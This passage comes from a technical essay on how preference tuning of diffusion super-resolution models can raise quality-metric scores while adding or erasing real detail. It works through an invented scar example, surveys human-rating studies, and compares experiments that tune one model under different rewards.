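$$p^*(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(y) = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p^*\big) + \beta \log Z(y).$$

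The last term does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $p = p^*$. The DPO loss has the same optimum.

The tuned model therefore keeps the untuned model's range of outputs and multiplies the probability of each by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to scaling. For two outputs $a$ and $b$, $Z(y)$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(a \mid y)}{p^*(b \mid y)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b \mid y)}\; e^{\,[r(a,y) - r(b,y)]/\beta}.$$

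If one output's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, tuning multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. When $\beta$ is large, tuning changes little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ shrinks towards 0, the model concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the untuned model could produce. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objective's optimum can be this narrow, so the narrowing need not be a sign of faulty training.

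Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same objective as an application of Bayes' theorem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a version of this reading in which the untuned model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the likelihood, the term that normally carries the evidence. This raises a difficulty for restoration, because an untuned restoration model already approximates the posterior given the degraded input. Tuning updates it a second time, and the new "evidence" may reflect what judges like more than what was in the scene.

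### Plain skin and scars

In an invented example, a patch of skin is so blurred that nobody can tell whether it was plain or scarred. Of the originals that could have produced it, 70% were plain and 30% were scarred. An untuned model that samples in these proportions is wrong 42% of the time. It shows plain skin where there was a scar in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of cases, and a scar where there was plain skin in another 21%.

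Now tune the model with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for plain skin and 0 for scars. Plain skin gets a weight of $0.7 \times e^2 = 5.17$ and scars keep a weight of 0.3, so the tuned model shows plain skin 5.17/5.47 = 94.5% of the time. Reversing the reward makes it show scars 76% of the time. For 1,000 such patches, 300 of them scarred, the expected results are:

| Model | Patches shown with a scar | Real scars erased | False scars added | Total wrong |
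|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 300 | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Tuned to prefer plain skin | 55 | 284 | 38 | 322 |
| Tuned to prefer scars | 760 | 72 | 532 | 604 |

The reward for plain skin lowers the error rate from 42% to 32%, so a benchmark that reports only average error would show an improvement. But only 16 of the 300 real scars survive, compared with 90 before tuning. Whether hallucination has increased depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. $\delta$ is negative if every false patch counts equally, but positive if erased scars count much more than added ones, as they might when someone is trying to identify a person.

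Even a moderate preference among judges can have this effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that judges choose plain skin over a scar in 73% of comparisons. Tuning on this preference reduces scars from 30% of outputs to 5.5% with $\beta = 0.5$, and to 0.8% with $\beta = 0.25$. Tuning at $\beta = 0.5$ has the same effect as adding readings from a second camera that is treated as 88% accurate but reports plain skin for every patch.

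The penalty does little to prevent this, because plain skin was already a common output. Tuning raises the average reward by 0.245 and incurs a penalty of only 0.095. By contrast, a strange artefact that the untuned model produces once in a million outputs would need a reward about 6.9 higher than everything else to make up half of the tuned model's outputs. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty is meant to keep the model near outputs that the reward model can score accurately, and to preserve variety. It can therefore help against bizarre images that exploit errors in the reward, but it protects much less against plausible false detail, which the untuned model already produces often.

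Departing from observed frequencies can be desirable. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception but should not state it as fact in half of its answers. In that case one answer is always correct, but no single answer is correct for all the skin patches, since 30% of them really are scarred.

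Actual training only approximates $p^*$, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out. The values of $\beta$ in published methods are also hard to compare with the one in this example. *FoA-SR* (Algarni and Ju, 2026) sets $\beta$ to 1,000, which does not necessarily make the penalty strong, because its loss replaces log-probabilities with the model's error in reconstructing each image, which is on a different scale. Training also lasts only 500 steps. The formula therefore gives only the direction in which a reward pulls a model, and the size of the change has to be measured.

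### Why tuning can leave the perception-distortion curve

The skin example is simple enough to calculate the perception-distortion curve exactly. Suppose that every input is this same patch. A model that shows plain skin with probability $q$ has an error rate of $0.7 - 0.4q$, and its total variation distance from the real distribution is $|q - 0.7|$. The best realism available at an error rate of at most $D$ is then

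$$P(D) = \frac{\max(0.42 - D,\; 0)}{0.4} \qquad \text{for } D \ge 0.3.$$

The untuned model is on this curve, with an error rate of 0.42 and a distance of 0. The model tuned to prefer plain skin is also on the curve, with an error rate of 0.322 and a distance of 0.245, so it is more accurate but less realistic than the untuned model. The model tuned to prefer scars has an error rate of 0.604 and a distance of 0.46. It is worse than the untuned model on both measures and is not on the curve. The same could happen with any reward for a look that is rarer in reality than in the pictures judges prefer, such as very crisp texture.

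More generally, suppose the untuned model samples exactly from the posterior. The formula for $p^*$ leaves it unchanged only if all its outputs for a given input have the same reward. Any other reward makes the outputs for that input less realistic. Blau and Michaeli's weaker definition of realism looks at all outputs together, so changes for one input could in principle cancel changes for another. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) proves that, when the degradation has no randomness, only posterior sampling is both perfectly realistic under this weaker definition and perfectly consistent, meaning that degrading the output again gives back the input. Tuning under the KL penalty only reweights outputs that were already consistent, so in that case the tuned model stays consistent and must lose realism. This last step is an inference from the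 theorem, which does not cover rewards.

Real models are not exact posterior samplers, so tuning can make them more realistic. If the untuned model showed scars in 50% of the patches instead of the correct 30%, a reward for plain skin would at first move it closer to the truth. But nothing in the objective makes it stop at 30%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the optimum is 12%.

Algarni and Ju tuned one super-resolution model with different rewards and found that a reward based on the output alone worsened both PSNR and FID, while a reward based on the true original improved both. Preference scores can exceed those of real images, although a perfectly realistic model would match real images' average score on every no-reference metric. Zhang and colleagues had five reference versions of each test image, the original and four enhanced copies. The best-scoring version averaged 69.6 on MUSIQ, while one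 of their tuned models averaged 72.7. Increases beyond the references' score cannot be explained by a closer match to the references.

### What the reward can see

The errors a reward can discourage depend on the information it receives. Some rewards use the output alone, some compare it with the degraded input, and others compare it with the true original.

| Information used | Errors it can penalize | Errors it can miss |
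|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Blur, noise, malformed faces, garbled text | Natural-looking content that contradicts the input or the original |
| Output and degraded input | The same visible flaws, and content that contradicts the input | False content that fits the input |
| Output and true original | Any difference from the original that its measure registers | Differences to which its measure gives little weight |

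A reward based on the output alone cannot show whether an unusual feature was in the scene. *IRPO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a term to remove rain from photographs. Rain streaks mostly run in one direction, so the term compares the average strength of horizontal and vertical brightness changes in the output and is highest when they are equal. A fence of vertical bars creates the same imbalance as rain, so on its own the term would also reward a model for weakening the fence. *IRPO* gives it 30% of the total weight, and most of the remaining terms compare the output with the original.

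Learned quality metrics share this limitation. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,270 sets of images in which people had judged at least one enhanced version worse than the original. In 95% of the sets, MUSIQ ranked a worse version above one that people had judged similar to the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the flaws may be impossible to recognize without a reference image.

The appearance of an output can reveal little about its accuracy. Algarni and Ju generated four restorations for each of 500 inputs and ranked them twice, once with no-reference metrics and once with full-reference metrics. The two rankings had different winners for 78.4% of the inputs. Unrelated rankings of four candidates would have different winners 75% of the time, and the average rank correlation was close to zero, at −0.03. Among restorations that differed only in their starting noise, the no-reference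 score therefore gave almost no information about which one was closest to the original, but the two rewards were not strongly opposed.

A reward that also takes the degraded input can penalize outputs that contradict it, such as a closed window where the input shows an open one. But when two possible originals, $a$ and $b$, fit the input equally well, the reward gives each a fixed value, whichever was real. If the values are equal, the formula keeps the untuned model's odds between them. If $a$ has the higher value, tuning shifts the odds toward $a$, even when $b$ was real.

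A reward based on the true original can make that distinction during training. The tuned model cannot, because in use it receives only the degraded input. What it can learn is therefore governed by the average reward over all the originals behind that input,

$$\bar{r}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, x_{\text{true}}) \mid y\big],$$

and $\bar r$ takes the place of $r$ in the formula for $p^*$. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the model shows the skin correctly and 0 otherwise. Plain skin then earns 0.7 on average and a scar earns 0.3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned model shows plain skin 84% of the time and has an error rate of 36%. As $\beta$ approaches 0 it shows plain skin always, the error rate falls to 30%, and no scar survives. Even a reward for nothing but correctness can hide rare truths, as picking the most probable tile did in Blau and Michaeli's experiment.

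To protect the scars, a developer would have to reward a correct scar more than correct plain skin. If the scar reward is 7/3 as large, the two average rewards are equal and the model keeps its original proportions. Raising the scar reward further would recover more real scars but also add more false ones, and no setting can make the model show scars only on the patches that had them.

Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefReward-SR* that full-reference rewards penalize plausible but slightly misplaced detail too heavily because these rewards require a close spatial match. They also criticize no-reference metrics because a model can change a person's identity and still score well. Their own tuning reward is the sum of a score that compares the output with the input, an LPIPS penalty based on the original, and a no-reference quality score. In such a sum, a large enough gain in apparent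 quality can outweigh a penalty for false content, so the weights matter as much as the information each term receives.

### What informed judges can remove

The skin example is unfavourable to preference tuning because it assumes that the blur has removed all the evidence and that the untuned model already samples in the right proportions. In practice, a degraded input often contains evidence that a model has failed to use, and judges who see the input can correct the mistake.

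Song and colleagues built their reward from judgments of this kind. Annotators saw the low-resolution image with four candidates and ranked the candidates by whether the detail agreed with the input and whether the objects looked natural and undistorted. A candidate that turned a blurred dog into a sharp cat would rank poorly under these criteria, even if it were the best-looking picture. About half of the prospective annotators failed to qualify. At least three qualified annotators ranked each of the 4,699 sets in the final dataset.

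Suppose the untuned model also draws a dark tattoo on the skin patch in 10% of its outputs, although the input clearly rules one out. Plain skin and scars share the other 90% in the same proportions as before, and the total error rate is 47.8%. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 0 for the tattoo and 1 for the other two cuts tattoos to 1.5% of outputs and the error rate to 42.9%. The ratio of plain skin to scars does not change, so preference tuning here reduces hallucinations without erasing more of the scars. A smaller $\beta$ would bring the error rate closer to 42%, but it could not fall below that without favouring plain skin.

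Selecting among several samples can have a similar benefit without retraining. If one restoration in five has a malformed face, four independent samples will all be malformed only 0.16% of the time. In every other case, a judge that always recognizes malformed faces can pick a restoration without one.

Both results depend on judges staying neutral between plain skin and scars. Song and colleagues allowed ties, which makes neutrality possible. But they also asked annotators to mark down distortions, and a real scar in a restored face can look like a distortion. Their experts then removed sets in which the candidates were nearly indistinguishable or the annotators disagreed substantially. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may remove many of the cases in which different originals fit the input equally well. The reward model would then have few examples from which to learn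 neutrality. If a judge prefers plain skin, choosing the best of four samples removes even more scars than the tuning in the earlier example. The chosen sample shows a scar only when all four do, which happens 0.8% of the time.

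## Do viewers and quality metrics prefer invented detail?

In the skin example, tuning erased real scars because the judges preferred plain skin. Experiments are needed to find out whether real viewers and metrics also favour false detail, and the answer may depend on whether raters see only the output, or also the degraded input or the true original. The studies below test the signals that preference tuning relies on, but they don't compare models before and after tuning, so they give only indirect evidence about $\delta$.

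### Rating an output on its own

*DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 14,000 super-resolved images, 10,000 from ten diffusion methods and 4,000 from four non-diffusion methods. The inputs were clean, detailed photographs shrunk by a factor of two or four, some with added blur, noise or JPEG compression. More than 80 people rated the outputs on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent", without seeing the input or the original. Each output's mean opinion score is the average of at least 13 ratings.

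Kukuzei and colleagues acknowledge that an attractive image may score highly under this procedure even if it misrepresents the scene. They show one output that viewers perceived as better than its original, but do not report how often this happened or the average score for either group of methods.

They do report how well 51 metrics and metric variants predict the ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.65 for the non-diffusion outputs but only 0.27 for the diffusion outputs. The best correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.40 among full-reference metrics and from 0.81 to 0.43 among no-reference metrics. The correlation for MUSIQ, which several tuning methods use in their rewards, fell from 0.61 to 0.27. A higher MUSIQ score is therefore weak evidence that viewers will like a diffusion model's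 output, and even weaker evidence that the output is accurate.

A small model trained on part of the dataset predicted these ratings better, reaching a correlation of 0.76 on diffusion outputs that Kukuzei and colleagues had held back. Used as a reward, such a model would reflect viewers' taste much more closely, but it would have learned from people who could not check the content.

Viewers gave slightly higher ratings to diffusion outputs that were closer to the originals, which they had never seen (the correlation between PSNR and ratings was 0.26). This seems to count against the idea that viewers favour invention, but the figure mixes different photographs and different amounts of damage, and a lightly damaged photograph is easier to restore both attractively and accurately. Among the fourfold enlargements alone, the correlation was 0.15. Preference tuning compares outputs for the same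 input, so correlations within a single scene are more relevant.

### Choosing between versions of the same scene

Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, had people compare the original and seven models' outputs for each of 312 photographs. At least 15 people judged each pair of images in a dark room and picked the one with better perceptual quality.

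Within a scene, the images people chose tended to score lower on PSNR and SSIM, which measure closeness to the original. On the DIV2K photographs, the average correlations were −0.08 for PSNR and −0.35 for SSIM, and on DRealSR both were about −0.35. CLIP-IQA, a no-reference metric, correlated positively with people's choices, at 0.59 on DIV2K and 0.27 on DRealSR. Su and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to PSNR and SSIM favouring smooth averages. The seven models also differed considerably in sharpness, so people may have preferred sharper images without preferring false content to true content.

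The originals also had the highest average scores. On DIV2K, where most originals are high quality, a model's output ranked first for only a small fraction of the photographs. On Set5 and Set14, two old test sets with 19 images between them, outputs ranked first more than half the time, but random choices would have put an output first 87.5% of the time because seven outputs competed with each original. Raters therefore usually preferred real detail to invented detail when the original was sharp, although nobody had asked them about accuracy. In preference tuning, however, the candidates are often all model outputs, so raters cannot choose the real detail.

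Su and colleagues also noticed that hallucinations covering a small area could strongly affect people's choices. In one photograph, the diffusion model SeeSR turned part of a white cloud into a seagull's wing, which substantially lowered viewers' opinion of the image. Unlike raters in *DISRQAD*, raters in this study saw two versions of the scene, and a second version can reveal that something in the first is odd.

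Kukuzei and colleagues tested more directly how seeing the original affects ratings, in a pilot with five outputs for each of ten photographs. People rated each output once alone and once beside the original, and also chose between pairs of outputs. Ratings of the output alone agreed more closely with the pairwise choices than ratings beside the original did. This could mean that seeing the original changes what people rate highly, but the evidence is thin. The comparison fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to only five outputs at a time, and the researchers caution that the pilot does not establish which procedure is better in general.

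### Rating an output beside the original

Showing raters the original does not ensure that they judge accuracy. In *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues had 240 people compare about 179,000 generated images with their originals to build the DiffIQA dataset. Raters called the generated image better in 40.9% of individual judgments, worse in 43.2% and similar in the rest. But the model that made these images had received either the original or a slightly degraded copy, so the figures are weak evidence about detail invented for a badly damaged input. Raters also averaged only about 3.4 seconds per comparison.

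In a second experiment, SRIQA-Bench, Chen and colleagues told raters to put fidelity first and to choose the better-looking image only if both were about equally faithful. Forty people compared the outputs of ten super-resolution methods, with the original shown between the two candidates. PSNR still agreed with their choices in only 34.7% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, while LPIPS agreed in 65.8%. The raters evidently did not equate fidelity with small pixel differences, and they may still have given sharpness considerable weight.

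Two later studies tested for false content more directly. In *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025) showed people 723 outputs beside their originals and asked whether the meaning had changed. At least 12 people answered yes or no for each output, and they largely agreed on most of them. They chose the outputs to cover the whole range of similarity, so the share judged to be altered does not show how often models make such errors.

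In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) had 200 people rate hallucination from 1 to 5 in 540 outputs of six generative models, each again shown beside the original. Each output received about 20 ratings. Raters were asked to consider changes in content and visual attributes but to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone. *Hallucination Score* reports a smaller study of this kind, in which eleven people rated 276 outputs.

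The table gives Spearman correlations between common metrics and human judgments in four of these studies. Higher numbers mean closer agreement.

| Metric | Quality of diffusion output alone (Kukuzei and colleagues) | Better-looking version, DIV2K (Su and colleagues) | Change of meaning (Rocafort and colleagues) | Hallucination (Ryou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
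| SSIM | 0.27 | −0.35 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.28–0.30 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| DISTS (full-reference) | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| MUSIQ | 0.27 | not tested | not tested | −0.01 |

CLIP-IQA scores tracked people's choices of the better-looking image fairly well but were nearly uncorrelated with whether the content was right, much like the no-reference rankings that Algarni and Ju compared with full-reference ones. The metric therefore did not systematically favour hallucinated images. A reward of this kind can still cause problems, because it gives a model no reason to avoid a false detail that raises the score.

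LPIPS did well in Rocafort and colleagues' study of faithfulness and badly in Ryou and colleagues' study, probably because the test images differed. Rocafort and colleagues used varied and sometimes severe damage, and their outputs ranged from nearly perfect to unrecognizable. Ryou and colleagues only shrank their images fourfold, so the differences between outputs were subtler. LPIPS may therefore detect a ruined image but fail to rank two good-looking restorations by how much false detail they contain.

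Comparisons between models also showed that more attractive outputs were not always more faithful. Rocafort and colleagues found many changes of meaning in outputs from SeeSR, which had scored highly for perceptual quality in earlier evaluations. StableSR, an older diffusion model with less attractive results, mostly preserved the content. But avoiding generated detail did not guarantee faithfulness. The non-diffusion models BSRGAN and SwinIR often produced images that were both unattractive and unfaithful, because heavily blurred inputs resulted in vague, unrecognizable structures.

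### When metrics reward the less faithful version

Comparisons between models don't show whether a single change can raise quality scores while making an image less faithful. Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *SRSR*. SeeSR guides its restoration with words that another network extracts from the degraded input, and wrong or misplaced words can cause hallucinations. In one image, the mistaken tag "camouflage" led SeeSR to add camouflage-like patterns to stones.

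*SRSR* is a modification of SeeSR that needs no retraining. It discards words that it cannot match to a region of the image, and restricts each remaining word to its own region. Where no word applies, it switches off the text guidance. Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues removed these last two steps one at a time and measured the results on the RealSR photographs:

| Version | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) |
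|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SeeSR | 25.17 | 0.301 | 69.77 | 0.661 |
| Full *SRSR* | 26.40 | 0.272 | 62.88 | 0.541 |
| Text guidance left on everywhere | 25.27 | 0.301 | 69.91 | 0.668 |
| Words not restricted to regions | 26.40 | 0.274 | 62.99 | 0.546 |

Leaving the text guidance on everywhere lowered PSNR by 1.1 dB and worsened every other full-reference metric, but improved all four no-reference metrics, including MUSIQ. Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues report that visual quality also fell. A developer tuning for MUSIQ would therefore have kept the guidance on. Letting words influence the whole image had a much smaller and less consistent effect. PSNR barely changed, LPIPS worsened slightly, and three of the four no-reference metrics improved slightly while the fourth worsened slightly.

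Part of the seven-point difference in MUSIQ may reflect sharpness, because text guidance can strengthen texture as well as add wrong objects. The scores do not separate the two effects, and nobody counted the hallucinations in each version. The evidence that false content was involved comes from example images, such as one in which the original SeeSR turned stones and weeds into a cat's face.

Human preferences did not match the metrics' ranking. Two annotators saw each degraded input with outputs from the original SeeSR and full *SRSR*, and chose between them on sharpness, realism and preservation of detail. They chose *SRSR* more often on both RealSR and DRealSR, even though its average MUSIQ score on DRealSR was 54.0, against 64.9 for SeeSR. Two people are too few to represent viewers in general, and seeing the degraded input may have helped them recognize false content. Still, this shows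 that a no-reference metric can give higher scores to images that people reject, so tuning on such a metric may do harm that tuning on human choices would avoid.

### False detail that looks wrong and false detail that looks right

Viewers can penalize a hallucination without seeing a reference image if it looks wrong, as Jin and colleagues' Type I hallucinations do. Garbled letters and misshapen faces are the clearest cases, since people know what letters and faces should look like. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe a generated image that is sharper than the original in one area but has visibly distorted text in another. Their raters, who had instructions to mark down deformed or fake detail, judged the original better. Because of those instructions, this is weaker evidence of what viewers prefer on their own than the seagull's wing.

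Other hallucinations look plausible. Rocafort and colleagues show a rubber duck that SeeSR restored as a rubber parrot, and someone who saw only the output would have little reason to object. A no-reference score meant to measure whether an image's content is rational had a correlation of only 0.10 with their raters' judgments of changed meaning. This suggests that many of the changes were not visibly absurd, although the score may also be poor.

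Viewers may notice some errors in text and faces but miss others, depending on whether the result looks plausible. Garbled characters and distorted faces look wrong, but a viewer may not notice a crisp 0 in place of a 1 on a licence plate, or a well-formed face that belongs to a different person. Tuning a model on ratings of its outputs alone could therefore lead it to replace garbled characters with clean but incorrect ones.

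Whether tuning encourages a false detail can depend on how many judges notice it, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose a false detail makes an image sharper, which adds 0.5 to its reward, but judges who notice that the detail is false subtract 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges who don't notice prefer this image to a plainer version 62% of the time, and those who do notice prefer it 18% of the time. If 90% of judges notice garbled text, the image wins 23% of comparisons, and tuning will discourage such text. If 2% notice false leaves, the image wins 61%, and tuning will encourage them. Showing the same judges the original image could raise the share who notice the leaves to 50%. The image would then win 40% of comparisons, and tuning would discourage the false leaves.

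People may not notice false texture, or care about it, even when they can see the original. Ryou and colleagues used a vision-language model to ask questions about each original and output, then measured how much the answers differed. Differences in scenes, objects and text had a correlation of 0.54 with people's hallucination ratings, compared with only 0.20 for differences in colour, edges and texture. The raters saw the original beside the output and were told to consider visual attributes, but their scores mostly followed changes in meaning. Such ratings may be adequate for holiday photographs, but they would be a poor guide where a faint texture carries the information, as it can in a medical scan.

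## Experiments that change only the reward

Ratings and metrics can favour false detail, but a model trained on them will not necessarily produce more of it. The most direct test is to tune copies of one restoration model under different rewards and compare their outputs. This isolates the effect of the reward better than comparing a tuned copy with the untuned model, since extra training alone may cause part of $\delta$. *Hallucination Score*, Wu and colleagues, and Algarni and Ju report experiments of this type on super-resolution models. Only *Hallucination Score* measured hallucination directly, while the other two studies relied on image metrics.

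### GPT-4o as a judge of hallucination

*Hallucination Score* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as the judge. The model receives written instructions, the degraded input, the restored output and the true original, and returns a whole number from 1 to 5 with a short explanation. A score of 5 means no hallucination, and 3 means minor added content, typically texture. A score of 1 means several severe errors, such as invented objects, wrong text or distorted faces. One output scored 1 because the restoration model PASD had replaced a dog's portrait and a photograph of two people with different pictures.

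The instructions tell GPT-4o not to count blur or missing detail, so bicubic enlargement, which adds no detail and looks very blurred, averages 4.67.

To check GPT-4o's scores, eleven people rated 276 outputs that three models made from 92 photographs. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating and differed from it about as much as individual raters' scores did. Six repeat runs on 3,000 images gave nearly the same scores. Ryou and colleagues later gave the same instructions to a different model, Qwen3-VL, and also found a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings of their own 200 raters. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of images, but not for relying on the score of any single image.

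*Hallucination Score* then compared GPT-4o's scores with other metrics on 12,000 outputs from four untuned models. Outputs with higher MUSIQ scores tended to contain more hallucination (a correlation of −0.23), and outputs with lower squared error tended to contain less (0.25). The MUSIQ correlation ranged from −0.10 to −0.26 across the individual models. Some of the MUSIQ correlation follows from GPT-4o's instructions, because blur lowers an image's MUSIQ score but doesn't count as hallucination. The correlations also mix easy and difficult photographs, so they can't be used to predict what happens when a developer trains a model to raise MUSIQ.

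### Adding a quality term to the reward

For that, *Hallucination Score* tuned SeeSR with rewards of the form

$$r = \cos\big(g(\hat{x}),\, g(x)\big) + \lambda\, m,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the output and $x$ the true original. The function $g$ extracts features with DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images whose features reflect objects and their parts as well as texture. The cosine is 1 when the features of the two images point in the same direction. The second term, $m$, is a quality term based on MUSIQ, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Every copy had 200 training steps with 32 images per step.

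The table shows results on 3,000 test images, cropped from photographs and then artificially degraded. The last three rows use squared error instead of DINO features as the faithfulness term.

| Reward | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | GPT-4o score (higher means less hallucination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned SeeSR) | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
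| DINO only | 23.51 | 0.251 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| DINO, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 23.63 | 0.250 | 63.8 | 3.97 |
| DINO, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| DINO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 22.81 | 0.266 | 73.4 | 3.61 |
| Squared error only | 25.94 | 0.453 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Squared error, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 26.08 | 0.446 | 51.0 | 3.38 |
| Squared error, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 25.63 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

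With DINO features, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 improved MUSIQ by 9.6 points but lowered the GPT-4o score by 0.36. The score fell by 0.12 over the first 6.5 points of MUSIQ improvement and by 0.24 over the last 3. Nothing else changed between these copies, so the heavier weight on MUSIQ is the likely cause, although the study reports only one result per setting and a repeat run might differ somewhat. The trend was less regular with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the score from 3.77 to 3.57, but doubling it again to 0.2 left the score almost unchanged at 3.60.

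All the DINO-tuned copies still hallucinated less than untuned SeeSR. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the setting the study chose for its main results, the score was 3.85, compared with 2.99 for untuned SeeSR. Blur cannot explain this improvement, because the tuned outputs had a slightly higher MUSIQ score and were sharper by a separate measure. The same reward raised the score for both SeeSR and PASD on all three test sets, by between 0.63 and 1.20. By GPT-4o's scores, $\delta$ is therefore negative for this reward. A quality term made the reward less effective against hallucination, but the comparison with the true original more than offset this.

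In the same six comparisons, PSNR fell by 0.7 to 3.0 dB. A model's output can therefore differ more from the original pixel by pixel while containing fewer false objects, so a drop in PSNR after tuning is not by itself evidence of more hallucination.

Squared error gave much weaker protection. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the tuned model beat untuned SeeSR by 2 dB in PSNR and by more than 6 points in MUSIQ, yet its GPT-4o score fell to 1.61. Because the scores are whole numbers, an average of 1.61 means at least 69% of outputs scored 1 or 2, compared with 38% before tuning. For this reward, $\delta$ is clearly positive.

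Adding this quality term to a reward of squared error alone raised MUSIQ by 31 points, improved LPIPS slightly and lowered PSNR by only 0.3 dB, but the GPT-4o score dropped from 3.65 to 1.61. A developer who checked only the usual metrics would have missed this drop. It probably happened because fine, sharp detail adds little to the squared error of a whole image, as in the earlier calculation with a false lesion, so the model could add whatever detail raised MUSIQ with almost no penalty.

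The improvement with DINO features needs an independent check. *Hallucination Score* chose these features partly because they correlated with GPT-4o's scores, and then used GPT-4o to grade the tuned models. The large drop under squared error does not have this problem, since nobody chose that reward to agree with GPT-4o. The eleven raters saw only outputs of untuned models, so their ratings cannot confirm the improvement. Ryou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between a DINO-based distance and their raters' judgments of hallucination, although they used a newer version of DINO and only one summary vector per image.

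### Faithful and aesthetic rewards on the same candidates

Wu and colleagues tuned their model with full-reference metrics, no-reference metrics, and both together. They report that full-reference metrics alone suppressed detail, no-reference metrics alone encouraged hallucination, and the combination kept the structure while adding natural detail. But they support this comparison only with example images.

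Algarni and Ju made a similar comparison and measured the results. They adapted FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters, to super-resolution, and ranked the same four candidates per input under two rewards. The "Faithful" reward combines PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, and the "Aesthetic" reward combines four no-reference metrics, including MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA. The best and worst candidates under each reward became the winner and loser of a training pair. They trained one copy of the model on each set of pairs for 500 steps, and another on pairs chosen by the average of the two rewards, which they call "Hybrid".

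With four candidates per input, the two rewards picked different winners for 78.4% of the inputs, close to the 75% expected by chance. With eight candidates, they differed for 90.8%, against an expected 87.5%. The Aesthetic winner's Faithful score was on average about halfway between the best and worst of the four candidates, roughly where a random pick would be, so choosing the better-looking candidate did not mean choosing a less faithful one.

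Training on those choices nevertheless made the model less faithful. The results on the RealSR photographs include five metrics that none of the rewards used:

| Metric | Used in the rewards? | Untuned | Faithful | Aesthetic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | Faithful, Hybrid | 22.72 | 24.86 | 20.91 | 22.64 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Faithful, Hybrid | 0.279 | 0.250 | 0.404 | 0.325 |
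| MUSIQ (higher is better) | Aesthetic, Hybrid | 69.5 | 66.6 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| TOPIQ-FR (full-reference, higher is better) | No | 0.477 | 0.515 | 0.412 | 0.447 |
| AFINE-FR (full-reference, lower is better) | No | −0.741 | −0.914 | −0.461 | −0.602 |
| TOPIQ-NR (no-reference, higher is better) | No | 0.626 | 0.585 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| NIMA (no-reference, higher is better) | No | 4.80 | 4.63 | 5.15 | 5.04 |
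| FID (lower is better) | No | 110.0 | 107.1 | 123.8 | 121.1 |

Aesthetic tuning lowered PSNR by 1.8 dB and worsened both full-reference metrics that were not used in the rewards. TOPIQ-NR and NIMA improved, so the apparent gain in quality extended beyond the metrics in the reward. FID, which scores a whole collection of images, worsened. By these measures, the tuned model was less faithful and less realistic, which can happen when a reward favours a look that is rare in real photographs. The loss of realism is less certain because FID is unreliable on small test sets.

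The fall in faithfulness is surprising given that the two rankings were almost unrelated. Let $f$ be the faithfulness of an output and $r$ its Aesthetic reward. If the two are independent among the untuned model's outputs for an input, then under the optimum of the penalized reward the average faithfulness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[f\, e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[f].$$

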